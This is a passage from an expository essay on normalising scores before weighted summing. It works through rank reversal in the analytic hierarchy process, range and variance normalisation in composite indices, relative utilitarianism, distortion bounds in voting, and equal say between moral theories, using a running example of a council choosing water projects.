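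The best-known argument about such reversals concerns the analytic hierarchy process, a method of paired comparisons that Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. In its original form, now called the distributive mode, the options' scores on each criterion add up to 1, as they do after dividing by the sum. Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed that adding a copy of one option can change which option wins. Peng, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process*, reproduce the example, which has three equally weighted criteria. Its options are called P, Q and R here to distinguish them from the council's projects.

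| Option | First criterion | Second criterion | Third criterion | Priority | Priority with a copy of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.451 | 0.365 |
| Q | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.470 | 0.289 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.079 | 0.057 |

Q wins at first, but P wins once a copy of Q is added to the list. The copy raises the sum on the first criterion, where Q is strong, from 11 to 20, so each point on that criterion loses almost half its value. The sum on the second criterion, where P is strong, rises only from 11 to 12.

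Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the largest value instead. Saaty and Vargas defended the original method in *The legitimacy of rank reversal* (1984). They also found a case in which dividing by the largest value produced a rank reversal, according to Kazibudzki's *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified* (2022).

Their main defence is that copies can matter. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, borrow an example about a woman choosing between two hats in a small-town shop. She slightly prefers one, but when the shop assistant finds a copy of it, she buys the other because she doesn't want to meet somebody wearing the same hat. Her choice is sensible even though neither hat has changed.

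Schoner replies that if scarcity matters to the hat buyer, it should be a criterion of its own. Saaty and colleagues object that each option's score would then depend on which other options exist, which gives up the independence the critics were defending. They are right that the hat buyer is a counterexample to a rule meant for every choice. But dividing by the sum penalises copies whether or not the person cares about uniqueness. Schoner imagines someone choosing a summer activity for enjoyment and benefit to the heart. Tennis beats golf. The person then considers hiking and rates it the same as tennis on both criteria. Golf may now come first, even though the person prefers both tennis and hiking to it.

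The effect doesn't require copies either. In another of Schoner's examples, two options tie until a third is added. The third is worse than the first on one criterion and equal to it on the other, and adding it breaks the tie in favour of the second. Scarcity can't explain this, or why project E should help A.

Saaty and colleagues now recommend the distributive mode when the uniqueness of the best option matters. Otherwise they recommend an "ideal mode", which divides by the best option's score. To keep the ranking stable, users compare each new option with the original best option and let the new score exceed 1, which in effect fixes the end points after the first round. Barzilai and Golany, in *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices*, avoid rank reversal by multiplying scores instead of adding them.

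### Outliers and near-ties

An unusually good option can distort the scale as much as a bad one. Suppose the staff leave a regional dam in their table, although the council can't afford it. The dam would keep 20 per cent of the forest and supply 41,000 people, so the people measure now runs from 1,000 to 41,000. A, C and B score 0, 0.005 and 0.01 on that measure, which hardly distinguishes the three projects the council can afford. They still score 1, 0.571 and 0 on forest. Keeping the whole forest now counts as much as supplying about 57,000 people. A typing error that added a zero or two to one figure could distort the scale in the same way.

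The opposite happens when the options are nearly equal. If the projects supplied 1,199, 1,200 and 1,201 people, range normalisation would spread them over the whole interval from 0 to 1. A difference of two people would then count for as much as 70 per cent of the forest. If all three projects supplied exactly 1,200 people, the formula would divide by zero, and the council would have to drop the measure. The OECD handbook lists both distortions, by extreme values and by narrow ranges, as weaknesses of the method. Unbounded measures are more exposed to distortion by extreme values, because nothing limits how extreme a new value can be.

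### How often does the rule change the result?

Lund (1994), in *Utility Theory Violations by Multi-Criteria Hierarchical Weighting Methods*, measured how often dividing by the sum changes the winner. He generated 1,000 random decision problems for each combination of 2 to 20 options and 2, 5 or 10 criteria. For each problem, he found the best option by a weighted sum of the raw values, then repeated the calculation with the same weights after dividing the values by their sums. The two answers differed in 4.3 per cent of problems with 20 options and two criteria, and in 13.3 per cent with five options and ten criteria. Choosing at random would have given a different answer in 50 per cent of problems with two options, rising to 95 per cent with 20.

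These rates probably understate disagreement for measures as different as forest and people. Lund drew the values for all criteria from the same range, so each criterion had a similar sum, and dividing by those sums changed the exchange rates only by chance. The sums become more alike as the number of options grows, which may be why disagreement was rarest with 20 options. Saaty and colleagues say that the distributive mode, the ideal mode and utility functions agree surprisingly often, except when the list contains copies or near copies of an option.

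Kelemen and colleagues changed only the end points of one of the 40 indicators in the Environmental Performance Index, the one that measures the condition of wildlife habitats. The original end points were 0 and 1, but the countries' values ran from 0.252 to 0.786. Using these two values as the end points widened the gaps between countries as much as multiplying the indicator's weight by about 1.9. One country rose nine places in the part of the index that covers ecosystems, and countries moved by up to four places in the overall ranking. Kelemen and colleagues chose this indicator partly because changing it had the largest effect, so changing most of the others would affect the rankings less.

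They also studied the European Union's Digital Economy and Society Index, which ranks the 27 member states on 33 indicators. In the 2022 edition, the upper end point for the share of businesses using artificial intelligence was 75 per cent, but the highest share in any country was Denmark's 24 per cent. Lowering the end point to 39 per cent moved Denmark from second place to first, ahead of Finland, and two other pairs of adjacent countries in the ranking swapped places. Replacing the end points of all 33 indicators with the lowest and highest observed values produced 11 changes in the ranking. The researchers also used a computer to search for the end points that would change the ranking most, and with those Belgium fell from 16th to 21st. They list 17 indices that use end points of this kind.

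In a more recent review, *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, Mazurek and Calvo (2025) collect the known types of rank reversal and their causes but don't estimate how common reversals are. They note that reversals also affect ordinary weighted sums and several other methods, and recommend normalisations that don't depend on the list of options. They include division by the maximum among these, although a new option can raise the maximum.

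The OECD handbook advises builders to deal with outliers and very lopsided data first, then choose a rule that suits the data and the purpose of the index, and explain the choice. If all the indicators already share a standard, such as the percentage of businesses that use some tool, it says normalising may only hide information. It also advises testing how far the results change under other rules, and Kelemen and colleagues would extend such tests to the end points. The council could test the rules quickly by checking the rate each one gives. C wins only if the whole forest is worth between 500 and about 667 people, and of the four rules in the first table, only range normalisation gives a rate in that band.

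## Why give every person's utility the same range?

A council that distrusts range normalisation can ask how many people's water supply the whole forest is worth, but there is no equivalent question when adding up different people's utilities. A person's preferences over lotteries do not determine the unit of their utility, so the choice of units can favour either of the two travellers who wanted the ticket to Cardiff.

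Economists and philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* separates comparisons of levels from comparisons of differences. Comparing levels means asking whether one person is as well off as another, in the same outcome or a different one. Comparing differences means asking whether one person would gain as much from a change as another would lose. Adding utilities to rank outcomes requires only comparisons of differences, because the zeros of the scales cancel out. The economist Lionel Robbins objected in the 1930s to comparing people's utilities at all, and many economists still agree with him.

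### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that a few assumptions are enough to make society's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities. Karni and Weymark (2023), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state the main ones in this form:

- Every person's preferences over lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- Society's preferences, meaning those of whoever judges on everyone's behalf, meet them too.
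- If everyone likes one lottery at least as much as another, so does society. If someone also strictly prefers it, society strictly prefers it.

Economists call the last assumption the strong Pareto condition. Society's utility for an option *x* is then

*U*(*x*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*u*<sub>n</sub>(*x*) + *c*,

where all the weights can be positive and *c* is a constant.

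Society has to combine people's utilities by taking a weighted sum. If two lotteries give everyone the same expected utilities, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be indifferent too. Society's judgement therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. Society also follows expected utility, so it must value an even chance of two outcomes at the average of their values. A weighted sum meets this requirement, but the product of utilities used in the Nash bargaining solution does not. Suppose two people have utilities of 1 and 0 in one outcome and 0 and 1 in another. The product is 0 in both outcomes, so an even chance of the two should also be worth 0. But that even chance gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, and the product of those is 0.25.

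Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fix the weights or the units that would give them a meaning, and its assumptions don't require the weights to be fair. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, imagine two planners the theorem allows, one who almost ignores people with "bad taste" and another who protects minorities by giving extra weight to anyone with unusual preferences.

Amartya Sen raised a further doubt in 1976, which Weymark later formalised. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent a person's choices between lotteries, but they may not measure how well off the person is. If well-being were the square root of utility, for example, the utilities would still represent people's choices, but their sum would not be the sum of people's well-being.

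### Scaling each person from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism fixes the weights by range normalisation. It gives each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best outcome a utility of 1, then adds the results with equal weights.

Suppose the council drops its two measures and asks a forester, a farmer and a teacher about lotteries over the three projects. Each of them freely chooses a unit and a zero for their own utility scale.

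| Project | Forester | Farmer | Teacher | Sum | Forester, 0 to 1 | Farmer, 0 to 1 | Teacher, 0 to 1 | Sum, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 3 | 123 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 4 | 34 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 80 | 21 | 5 | 106 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.9 |

Project A has the highest raw sum because the forester's numbers span 100 points, while the farmer's span 10 and the teacher's 2. Yet A is the worst project for both the farmer and the teacher. Under relative utilitarianism, C ranks first.

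The same rescaling can change which policy is judged better. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, consider a firm that charges students $20 and adults $35, but would charge everyone $30 if the law required a single price. Economists usually compare such policies by consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay. Total consumer surplus is $82,500 with the single price and $71,250 with separate prices, so the single price looks better for consumers.

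Peitler and Schlag instead put each buyer on a scale from 0, for a price so high that they buy nothing, to 1, for a price equal to the firm's costs. Moving to the single price lowers students from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises adults from 0.25 to about 0.33. If there are as many students as adults, relative utilitarianism favours separate prices. If students make up less than about 29 per cent of the group, it favours the single price.

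### Which assumption makes the ranges equal?

The simplest derivation of relative utilitarianism is in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (Segal, 2000), which considers how a society should share out its resources. Its key axiom is that people agree it is equally bad to always give everything to one person, whoever that person is. Suppose people care only about their own share and get 0 utility if they receive nothing. If person *i* gets everything, the weighted sum is *w*<sub>i</sub>*m*<sub>i</sub>, where *m*<sub>i</sub> is the most utility that *i* could get. The axiom makes this product the same for everyone, so each weight must be proportional to 1/*m*<sub>i</sub>. But anyone who thinks one person would benefit far more than another from owning everything has a reason to reject the axiom.

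Karni and Weymark use less extreme conflicts. Suppose person *j* prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q*, person *k* prefers *q* to *p* equally strongly, and everyone else is indifferent. Their impartiality axiom requires society to be indifferent too. If each preference has strength *d*, then *w*<sub>j</sub>*d* − *w*<sub>k</sub>*d* = 0, so the two weights are equal.

The equal range comes from Karni and Weymark's definition of the strength of a preference as a difference in utility on the 0-to-1 scale. For example, the forester's preference for A over C has a strength of 0.2. If we measured strength in some other unit, the same axiom would give people equal weights in that unit. Karni and Weymark call their choice a normative judgement and accept that it doesn't follow from people's preferences.

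Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) starts from the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a social ranking meets a short list of mild-looking conditions. One of these conditions shares the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" with Luce and Raiffa's principle about adding options to a list, but it is a different requirement. Arrow's condition requires the social ranking of a set of options to depend only on people's preferences among those options.

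Arrow's condition prevents society from considering how strongly people prefer one option to another, because the strength shows only in comparisons with further options. When the council compares A with C, it can use the fact that the forester prefers A and the other two prefer C, but not the forester's score of 0.8 for C, which comes from comparing C with lotteries between A and B. Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's axioms, chiefly by no longer requiring society to ignore the strength of preferences, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weaker set. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) extends this approach to people with their own beliefs about how likely outcomes are.

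Börgers and Choo simplify the proof by looking at how a planner trades one person's utility against another's. They take two lotteries, *p* and *q*, between which the planner is indifferent. Person *i* prefers *p*, person *j* prefers *q*, and everyone else is indifferent. The planner's rate for these two people is

(*i*'s gain from *p* instead of *q*) / (*j*'s loss from *p* instead of *q*) = *w*<sub>j</sub> / *w*<sub>i</sub>,

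with gains, losses and weights all on the 0-to-1 scales. This is an implied exchange rate between people. Three axioms restrict it:

- Separability: the rate between two people depends only on their own preferences. The planner can no longer give someone extra weight for being in a minority.
- Invariance: the rate stays the same if someone changes their mind about a redundant option, one that everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the other options, provided it remains redundant. The planner can no longer penalise bad taste.
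- Anonymity: the planner treats people with the same preferences in the same way, whoever they are.

Together with the Pareto condition, these axioms imply that every rate equals 1. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo say the result describes how a planner who satisfied the axioms would behave, but they don't argue that planners ought to satisfy them.

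Dhillon (1995) derived the rule from similar axioms in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, although Börgers and Choo later found errors in the published version of her theorem. She thought that if any single axiom made people's utilities comparable, it must be anonymity, because it rules out different scales for different people.

In Börgers and Choo's proof, invariance, not anonymity, is the axiom that selects the range. Suppose we instead set everyone's worst outcome to 0 and made each person's utilities add up to the same total. This would also treat everyone alike and satisfy separability, but it would fail invariance. If someone came to like a middling option better, their utilities would be divided by a larger total, which would lower their weight even though their best and worst outcomes hadn't changed. Variance normalisation fails for a similar reason.

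### Are other scales just as fair?

Sen argued in 1970 that relative utilitarianism is only one of several rules that treat people symmetrically. The scale that computer scientists call unit-sum, on which each person's utilities add up to 1, illustrates his point. With each person's worst project still at 0, A gets 0.556, B 1.242 and C 1.202. B now wins, so the three residents' preferences have produced three different winners. The farmer cares about almost nothing but B and can put 0.909 of his unit of utility on it, while the forester has to divide his between A and C.

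A defender of the range can reply that unit-sum is sensitive to how the staff draw up the list. If they enter B twice under different names, the farmer must split his unit between the two entries. B's total falls to 0.726, and C wins with 0.992. Duplicate options caused the same problem in the original analytic hierarchy process. They don't change anyone's best or worst outcome, so they don't affect the result under relative utilitarianism.

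This is a good argument against unit-sum, but other symmetric scales remain. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* develops a suggestion by the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. It weights each person by the inverse of their just-noticeable difference, the smallest change they can detect. Someone who notices finer differences therefore counts for more. Karni and Weymark reply that even a real difference in sensitivity has no moral significance. This is again a judgement about fairness, which preferences over lotteries can't settle.

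Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, examines the theory that people are well off to the extent that the world is as they prefer, whether or not they feel satisfied. On that theory, he argues, the only way to compare two people is the zero-one rule, which puts each person's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0. By this rule, the traveller who merely finds Cardiff the least bad option is as well off there as the one who loves it. Hausman considers such comparisons unfair and concludes that the theory of well-being is wrong.

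In a critical note also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub replies that Hausman's arguments fail to show that the zero-one rule is the only candidate. She adds that if a theory of well-being had to allow ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories would face difficulties too.

Hausman's argument is weaker against someone who wants only to give people an equal say. A council can let each resident's scale run from 0 to 1 for the same reason it gives each resident one vote, without believing that the residents would be equally happy with their favourite projects.

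### Which outcomes should set the ends?

Giving everyone an equal say can still lead to a terrible decision when the list of outcomes is short. Peitler and Schlag take an example from a 2021 paper by Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under the first option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the fifth is cured and the other four get 1,000 toys each. If these are the only outcomes on the scale, the first option wins by 4 to 1, since each child's preference counts fully.

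Suppose the scale also includes, for each of the four healthy children, an outcome in which that child dies. Losing one toy then lowers a healthy child's utility by only a very small fraction of the range. If that fraction is a thousandth, the second option scores nearly 5 and the first still scores 4.

Peitler and Schlag therefore distinguish two versions of relative utilitarianism. One takes each person's best and worst outcomes from the menu, the options society can choose now. The other takes them from every outcome that could arise in that setting, including the four deaths. They prove that each version follows from a small change to Arrow's conditions. The first version ignores preferences about unavailable outcomes, but removing an option from the menu can change the ranking of the others. To keep the ranking stable when the menu changes, the second version uses preferences about outcomes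 that nobody can choose.

Karni and Weymark concede that adding an outcome which is best for only one person can reverse the ranking of the other outcomes, and call this arguably unsatisfactory. Suppose someone proposes project G, which the teacher rates at 23 on her original scale. The forester thinks it as bad as B, and the farmer thinks it as bad as A. The teacher's range grows from 2 to 20, so her score for C falls from 1 to 0.1 and her score for B from 0.5 to 0.05. B now wins with 1.05, while A, C and G get 1 each. The teacher prefers C to B, so adding a project she would love gives her a worse result.

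Aziz, in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, mentions a similar defect in rules for sharing out goods. If a group maximises the sum of normalised utilities, having more to share can leave one of its members worse off.

Using every possible outcome avoids such surprises, but if a person's utility has no upper limit, no outcome can be placed at 1. The council had the same problem with the number of people supplied.

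### Exaggerated preferences

People who know how their answers will be used may not answer honestly. Aziz points out that if a group adds up the utilities its members report, whoever reports the highest numbers for every item will get every item. Range normalisation prevents this because multiplying all of one's numbers by a thousand then doesn't change the result.

Giving everyone's utility the same range doesn't stop people from misreporting how much they value the options between their best and worst. With G on the list, B wins, and no option is worse for the forester. If he claims that C is worth 1 to him instead of 0.8, C's total rises from 1 to 1.2 and C wins. The teacher also prefers C to B, and she can raise C's total by more, by changing her score for it from 0.1 to 1.

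The same incentive exists in range voting, where voters score each candidate from 0 to 1 and the highest total wins. A voter who wants the most influence over the result has a reason to give 1 to every candidate above some cut-off and 0 to the rest. If everyone does this, range voting becomes approval voting, in which voters approve or reject each candidate. The economist Joel Sobel wrote a 1998 paper on how people might manipulate relative utilitarianism.

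Dhillon and Mertens weakened Arrow's condition so that they could use information about strength of preference, and such exaggeration removes much of that information. Exaggeration is also one of the arguments for variance normalisation, which would give scores at the extremes less weight because they have a larger variance.

### Why computer scientists normalise utilities

Computational social choice uses the tools of computer science to study voting and the division of goods. Researchers in the field often want to know how much welfare a voting rule can lose. Many rules use only voters' rankings of the options, and the distortion of such a rule is the highest possible ratio of the best achievable total utility to the total utility of the option it picks.

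If utilities can be any positive numbers, a rule that uses only rankings and always names a definite winner has unlimited distortion. When two voters disagree about two options, the rule has to pick one. The voter who loses might have got a utility of a million from the other option, while the voter who wins gets only 1 from the chosen one. The million could be any number, so the rule can't guarantee a limit on distortion.

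On the 0-to-1 scale, even simple plurality voting limits distortion. With *n* voters and *m* options, the winner has at least *n*/*m* first places. Each is worth 1, so the winner's total utility is at least *n*/*m*. No option's total can be more than *n*, so the distortion is at most *m*. With the council's three projects, a plurality vote therefore always picks one with at least a third of the highest possible total. In the original example, each project has one first place. If the council broke the tie in favour of A, A's total would be 1 out of a possible 1.9, or about 53 per cent.

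Aziz collects seven justifications for normalising in this field. Two are that results shouldn't depend on the scale people use and that each voter should have an equal say. A normalised score can also represent the share of a person's greatest possible happiness that an outcome provides, or the probability that the person will like an item. Another justification is the need for guarantees, which he calls "self-serving" because researchers then assume normalised utilities mainly to get results.

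He also shows what such guarantees imply about people's real utilities. Suppose an outcome achieves a fraction α of the highest normalised total. Then no other outcome can give everyone at least 1/α times as much utility and someone more than that, because its total would exceed the highest total. Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number doesn't affect whether that person would get at least 1/α times as much. The guarantee therefore holds whatever units people's real utilities have, and it requires no comparison between people.

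After a plurality vote on three projects, α is at least a third. This means that no other project could at least triple every resident's utility, measured from their worst outcome, and more than triple someone's. A meets this weak guarantee just by being the forester's favourite, even though it is the worst choice for both of his neighbours.

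## Is it better to equalise the spread than the range?

Range normalisation ignores whether the values between the best and the worst lie close together in the middle or pile up at the two ends. Other rules use every value. The most familiar is the standard score, or z-score:

(*x* − mean) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Standard scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so using them is a form of variance normalisation. The council's forest measure has a mean of 0.567 and a standard deviation of 0.287, while the people measure has a mean of 1,200 and a standard deviation of 163.3.

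| Project | Forest, standard score | People, standard score | Total | Total with E added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.162 | −1.225 | −0.062 | 1.552 |
| B | −1.279 | 1.225 | −0.054 | 0.055 |
| C | 0.116 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.973 |
| E | – | – | – | −2.579 |

The winners are the same as under range normalisation. C wins at first, adding the hopeless project E makes A win, and adding F instead makes B win.

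Two other measures of spread avoid squaring. The mean absolute deviation from the median is the average distance from the middle value. The mean absolute difference is the average gap across all pairs of options. Dividing by either gives another rule, with its own rate between forest and people. The last column below adds the regional dam that the council can't afford, with its 41,000 people, to the original three projects.

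| What the rule makes equal | People worth the whole forest | With E added | With the dam added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 571 | 1,714 | 57,143 |
| Standard deviation | 569 | 1,545 | 58,472 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 571 | 1,273 | 36,545 |
| Mean absolute difference | 571 | 1,520 | 48,080 |

With three options, both absolute measures give the same result as the range, because the distances from the middle value add up to the range and the gaps between the three pairs add up to twice the range. With four options the rules differ, but none of them solves the council's problem. A beats C at any rate above about 667, and adding either E or the dam pushes the rate above that under all four rules. The dam distorts the standard deviation slightly more than the range, because squaring magnifies large distances. On long lists, the standard deviation is less sensitive to an outlier.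 If one option in a hundred lies far from the rest, it adds its full distance to the range but only about a tenth of that distance to the standard deviation.

### Can general axioms choose between them?

D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci (2017), in *How to standardize (if you must)*, looked for the general form of a reasonable standardisation. Their main application is comparing researchers in different fields, since mathematicians publish much less than clinical researchers. A user first picks the statistics that matter about a group, such as its mean and standard deviation. The standardisation must then meet four conditions:

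- After standardising, every group has the same values of those statistics, for example a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- If two groups already agree on the statistics, a higher raw value in either group gets a higher score.
- A group that is already in standard form stays as it is.
- Within a group, a larger gap between raw values remains a larger gap between scores.

The last condition rules out ranks. Suppose that in one group of 100, ten members have a value of 6, one has 5 and the rest have 2. In another group of 100, nine have 6, one has 3 and the rest have 2. The member with 3 is tenth in its group and the member with 5 is eleventh, so the 3 ranks higher. But the 5 has the higher standard score, 2.09 compared with 0.55 for the 3.

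D'Agostino and colleagues prove that a standardisation of this kind can use at most two independent statistics. Their theorem covers statistics of location, such as the mean or minimum, and of dispersion, such as the range, provided that they scale in proportion to the values. If the standardisation uses two, the score must be the value minus a measure of location, divided by a measure of dispersion, apart from constants that are the same for every group. Both standard scores and range normalisation fit this form, the latter with the minimum as its location and the range as its dispersion. The axioms therefore leave the choice of dispersion open. In a weighted sum, only this choice affects the ranking, because the zeros of the scales have no effect on it.

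### Equal say between moral theories

The main argument for equalising the variance comes from work on moral uncertainty. Someone unsure which moral theory is true can give each theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Each theory gives an option a choice-worthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The option's expected choice-worthiness is then

credence in theory 1 × choice-worthiness on theory 1 + credence in theory 2 × choice-worthiness on theory 2 + …

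This is a weighted sum with credences as weights. It has the same problem as a sum of people's utilities, because a theory's judgements don't fix the unit of its scale. In 2000 the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed applying range normalisation to the theories in each decision.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for variance normalisation instead. They judge rules by the principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over a person's decisions. They suggest, more tentatively, that the same approach could help a government weigh welfare against environmental damage when the two have no common unit, which is the council's problem. Whether theories should have equal say is a separate dispute, and the three disagree about whether the principle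 shows how theories really compare.

The principle is vague without a definition of influence, so they begin with examples. Some moral theories are top-heavy, with nearly all options close to the best and a few far worse. Others are bottom-heavy, with nearly all options close to the worst and a few far better. If a top-heavy theory is a bottom-heavy one turned upside down, equal credence in the two should make them cancel out.

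Two rules that critics of the range have mentioned give unequal weight to a theory and its inversion. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why Lockhart did not equalise the gap between the maximum and the mean. Suppose a top-heavy theory puts 99 of 100 options at 1 and one at 0, while its bottom-heavy inversion puts 99 at 0 and one at 1. The gap between maximum and mean is 0.01 for the top-heavy theory and 0.99 for the bottom-heavy one, so dividing by the gap makes the top-heavy theory count 99 times as much. Amartya Sen suggested scaling each theory's values so that the worst option is at 0 and the values sum to 1. This equalises the gap between the mean and the minimum, and it favours the bottom-heavy theory by the same factor. The range and all three measures of spread treat the two theories alike.

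The case against equalising the range involves a different pair of theories. A two-level theory gives almost every option one of two values, as when violating rights is forbidden and everything else is about equally acceptable. An outlier theory gives most options similar values, but rates a few as extremely good or bad.

| Theory, with 100 options | Range | Standard deviation | Mean absolute deviation from the median | Mean absolute difference |
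|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level: 50 at 0, 50 at 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| Outlier: one at 0, 98 at 0.5, one at 1 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Range normalisation gives both theories the same width. Dividing by the standard deviation instead makes the outlier theory about seven times as wide as the two-level theory. Dividing by the mean absolute difference makes it about 25 times as wide, and dividing by the deviation from the median makes it 50 times as wide.

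Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate the problem with Sophie, who has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong and 99 per cent in a bounded utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. If both theories are given the same range, telling the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as moving from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom is on the utilitarian one.

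Suppose her family has four members, and each life saved counts as one unit on a utilitarian scale of 20 billion units. The expected gain from lying is 0.99 × 4 / 20 billion, or about 0.0000000002. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so she should tell the truth. This would hold even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001 per cent, because the expected loss would still be about 50 times the expected gain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that range normalisation gives two-level theories far too much say. They don't find it intuitively clear which of the three measures of spread handles such cases best, and turn to two more formal definitions of say.

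### Say as distance from indifference

A theory on which all options are equally choice-worthy has no effect on any decision. One can therefore measure a theory's influence by how far its values are from those of an indifferent theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with three theories and two options. Each theory is a point on a graph, and its values for the two options are the coordinates. The indifferent theories form the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal.

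| Theory | First option | Second option | Straight-line distance to the diagonal | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T<sub>1</sub> | −4 | 1 | 3.54 | 2.5 | 5 |
| T<sub>2</sub> | 3 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |
| T<sub>3</sub> | 4 | 1 | 2.12 | 1.5 | 3 |

The point on the diagonal nearest to T<sub>1</sub> has both coordinates at the mean, −1.5. The distance to it is √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.54. With *n* options, the squared distance to the nearest indifferent theory is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, so

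distance = √*n* × standard deviation.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this distance the standard deviation, ignoring a factor of √*n*. This makes no difference within one list, because the factor is the same for every theory, so equal distances mean equal variances. In the example, T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>2</sub> both become −1 for the first option and 1 for the second, and T<sub>3</sub> becomes the reverse.

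Other definitions of distance lead to other normalisation rules. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, the nearest indifferent theory has every value at the median, and equalising distance means equalising the mean absolute deviation from the median. If distance is the largest difference between coordinates, the nearest indifferent theory has every value halfway between the best and the worst. The distance is then half the range, so equalising it gives range normalisation.

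With two options, the three distances always agree about the rescaling, so the example can't show which is right. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance is not obviously correct, and say mathematical taste might favour any of the three. They observe that the grid and largest-difference distances are the two ends of an infinite family, and that straight-line distance is the only member that treats all directions in the space alike. The argument does, however, rule out equalising the gap between the mean and one extreme.

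A geometrical result seems at first to support the straight-line version. In *Geometry on the Utility Space*, Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) study the space in which each point is one possible set of preferences over lotteries. With three options, range normalisation represents these points as six edges of a cube, while setting the sum of the values to 0 and the sum of their squares to 1 represents them as a circle. The paper proves that if no option is special in advance, the only Riemannian metric that respects the structure of the space is the one that measures distances along a circle or sphere.

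But a Riemannian metric measures very short distances by a formula based on squares, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer squares to absolute differences. Durand and colleagues also had a different purpose, to define a neutral distribution of preferences with which to compare real voters. They assume that the options are symmetrical in advance, which suits candidates in an election better than sums of money.

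### Say as voting power

The other definition comes from voting theory, where a person's voting power is the chance that their vote decides an election if all combinations of the other votes are equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues adapt it by asking what happens when someone's credence in a theory rises very slightly and we don't know how the rest of their credence is divided.

Suppose a theory puts one option above another by a gap of *d*, but the other option leads in the weighted sum before the theory is added. Adding the theory with a small credence *p* reverses the order only if that lead is less than about *pd*. When *p* is tiny, the chance of so narrow a lead is proportional to *d*. A theory's total chance of changing a decision is therefore proportional to its average gap between pairs of options, which is its mean absolute difference. If equal say means an equal chance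 of changing a decision, theories must have the same mean absolute difference.

This measure gives a theory as much credit for changing a decision about a pinprick as for changing one about a million deaths. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that a theory's say should also reflect how much it gains, by its own standards, when the decision changes. The chance of changing the decision is proportional to the gap *d*, and the gain is *d* itself, so the expected gain is proportional to *d*². A gap of 4 contributes 16 times as much say as a gap of 1, because it is four times as likely to change the decision and the theory gains four times as much when it does. The average squared gap between two options chosen at random is twice the variance, so equal say now requires equal variance.

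A theory doesn't come with a unit for measuring the gain. One solution is to require that the normalisation used to measure each theory's say is also the one used to make the decision. Variance normalisation is then the only rule that gives every theory the same expected gain.

Both results depend on assumptions about ignorance. One is that the chance of an option being available doesn't depend on which other options are available, which is rarely true of real decisions. A council that can build one water project in a valley usually has several similar designs for that valley, and no chance of building another council's project.

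Equalising variance is the only rule that both definitions can support, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it the best statistical normalisation for this reason. But one definition supports it only if we choose to use squares, and the other only if we choose to count stakes. The choice to count stakes is better justified, because most moral theories treat some decisions as more important than others. However, someone who wants theories to win equally often, as voters with one vote each might, has a reason to equalise the mean absolute difference instead.

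### One decision or all of them?

Lockhart's rule is narrow, meaning it rescales theories separately for each decision, using only the options available in that decision. A broad rule fixes the scale once, using all the decisions a person might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad version, partly because every narrow statistical rule can lead to choices that go in a circle. Their example has three options, called X, Y and Z here.

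| Credence | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 in the first theory | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 in the second theory | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 in the third theory | 1 | 2 | 0 |

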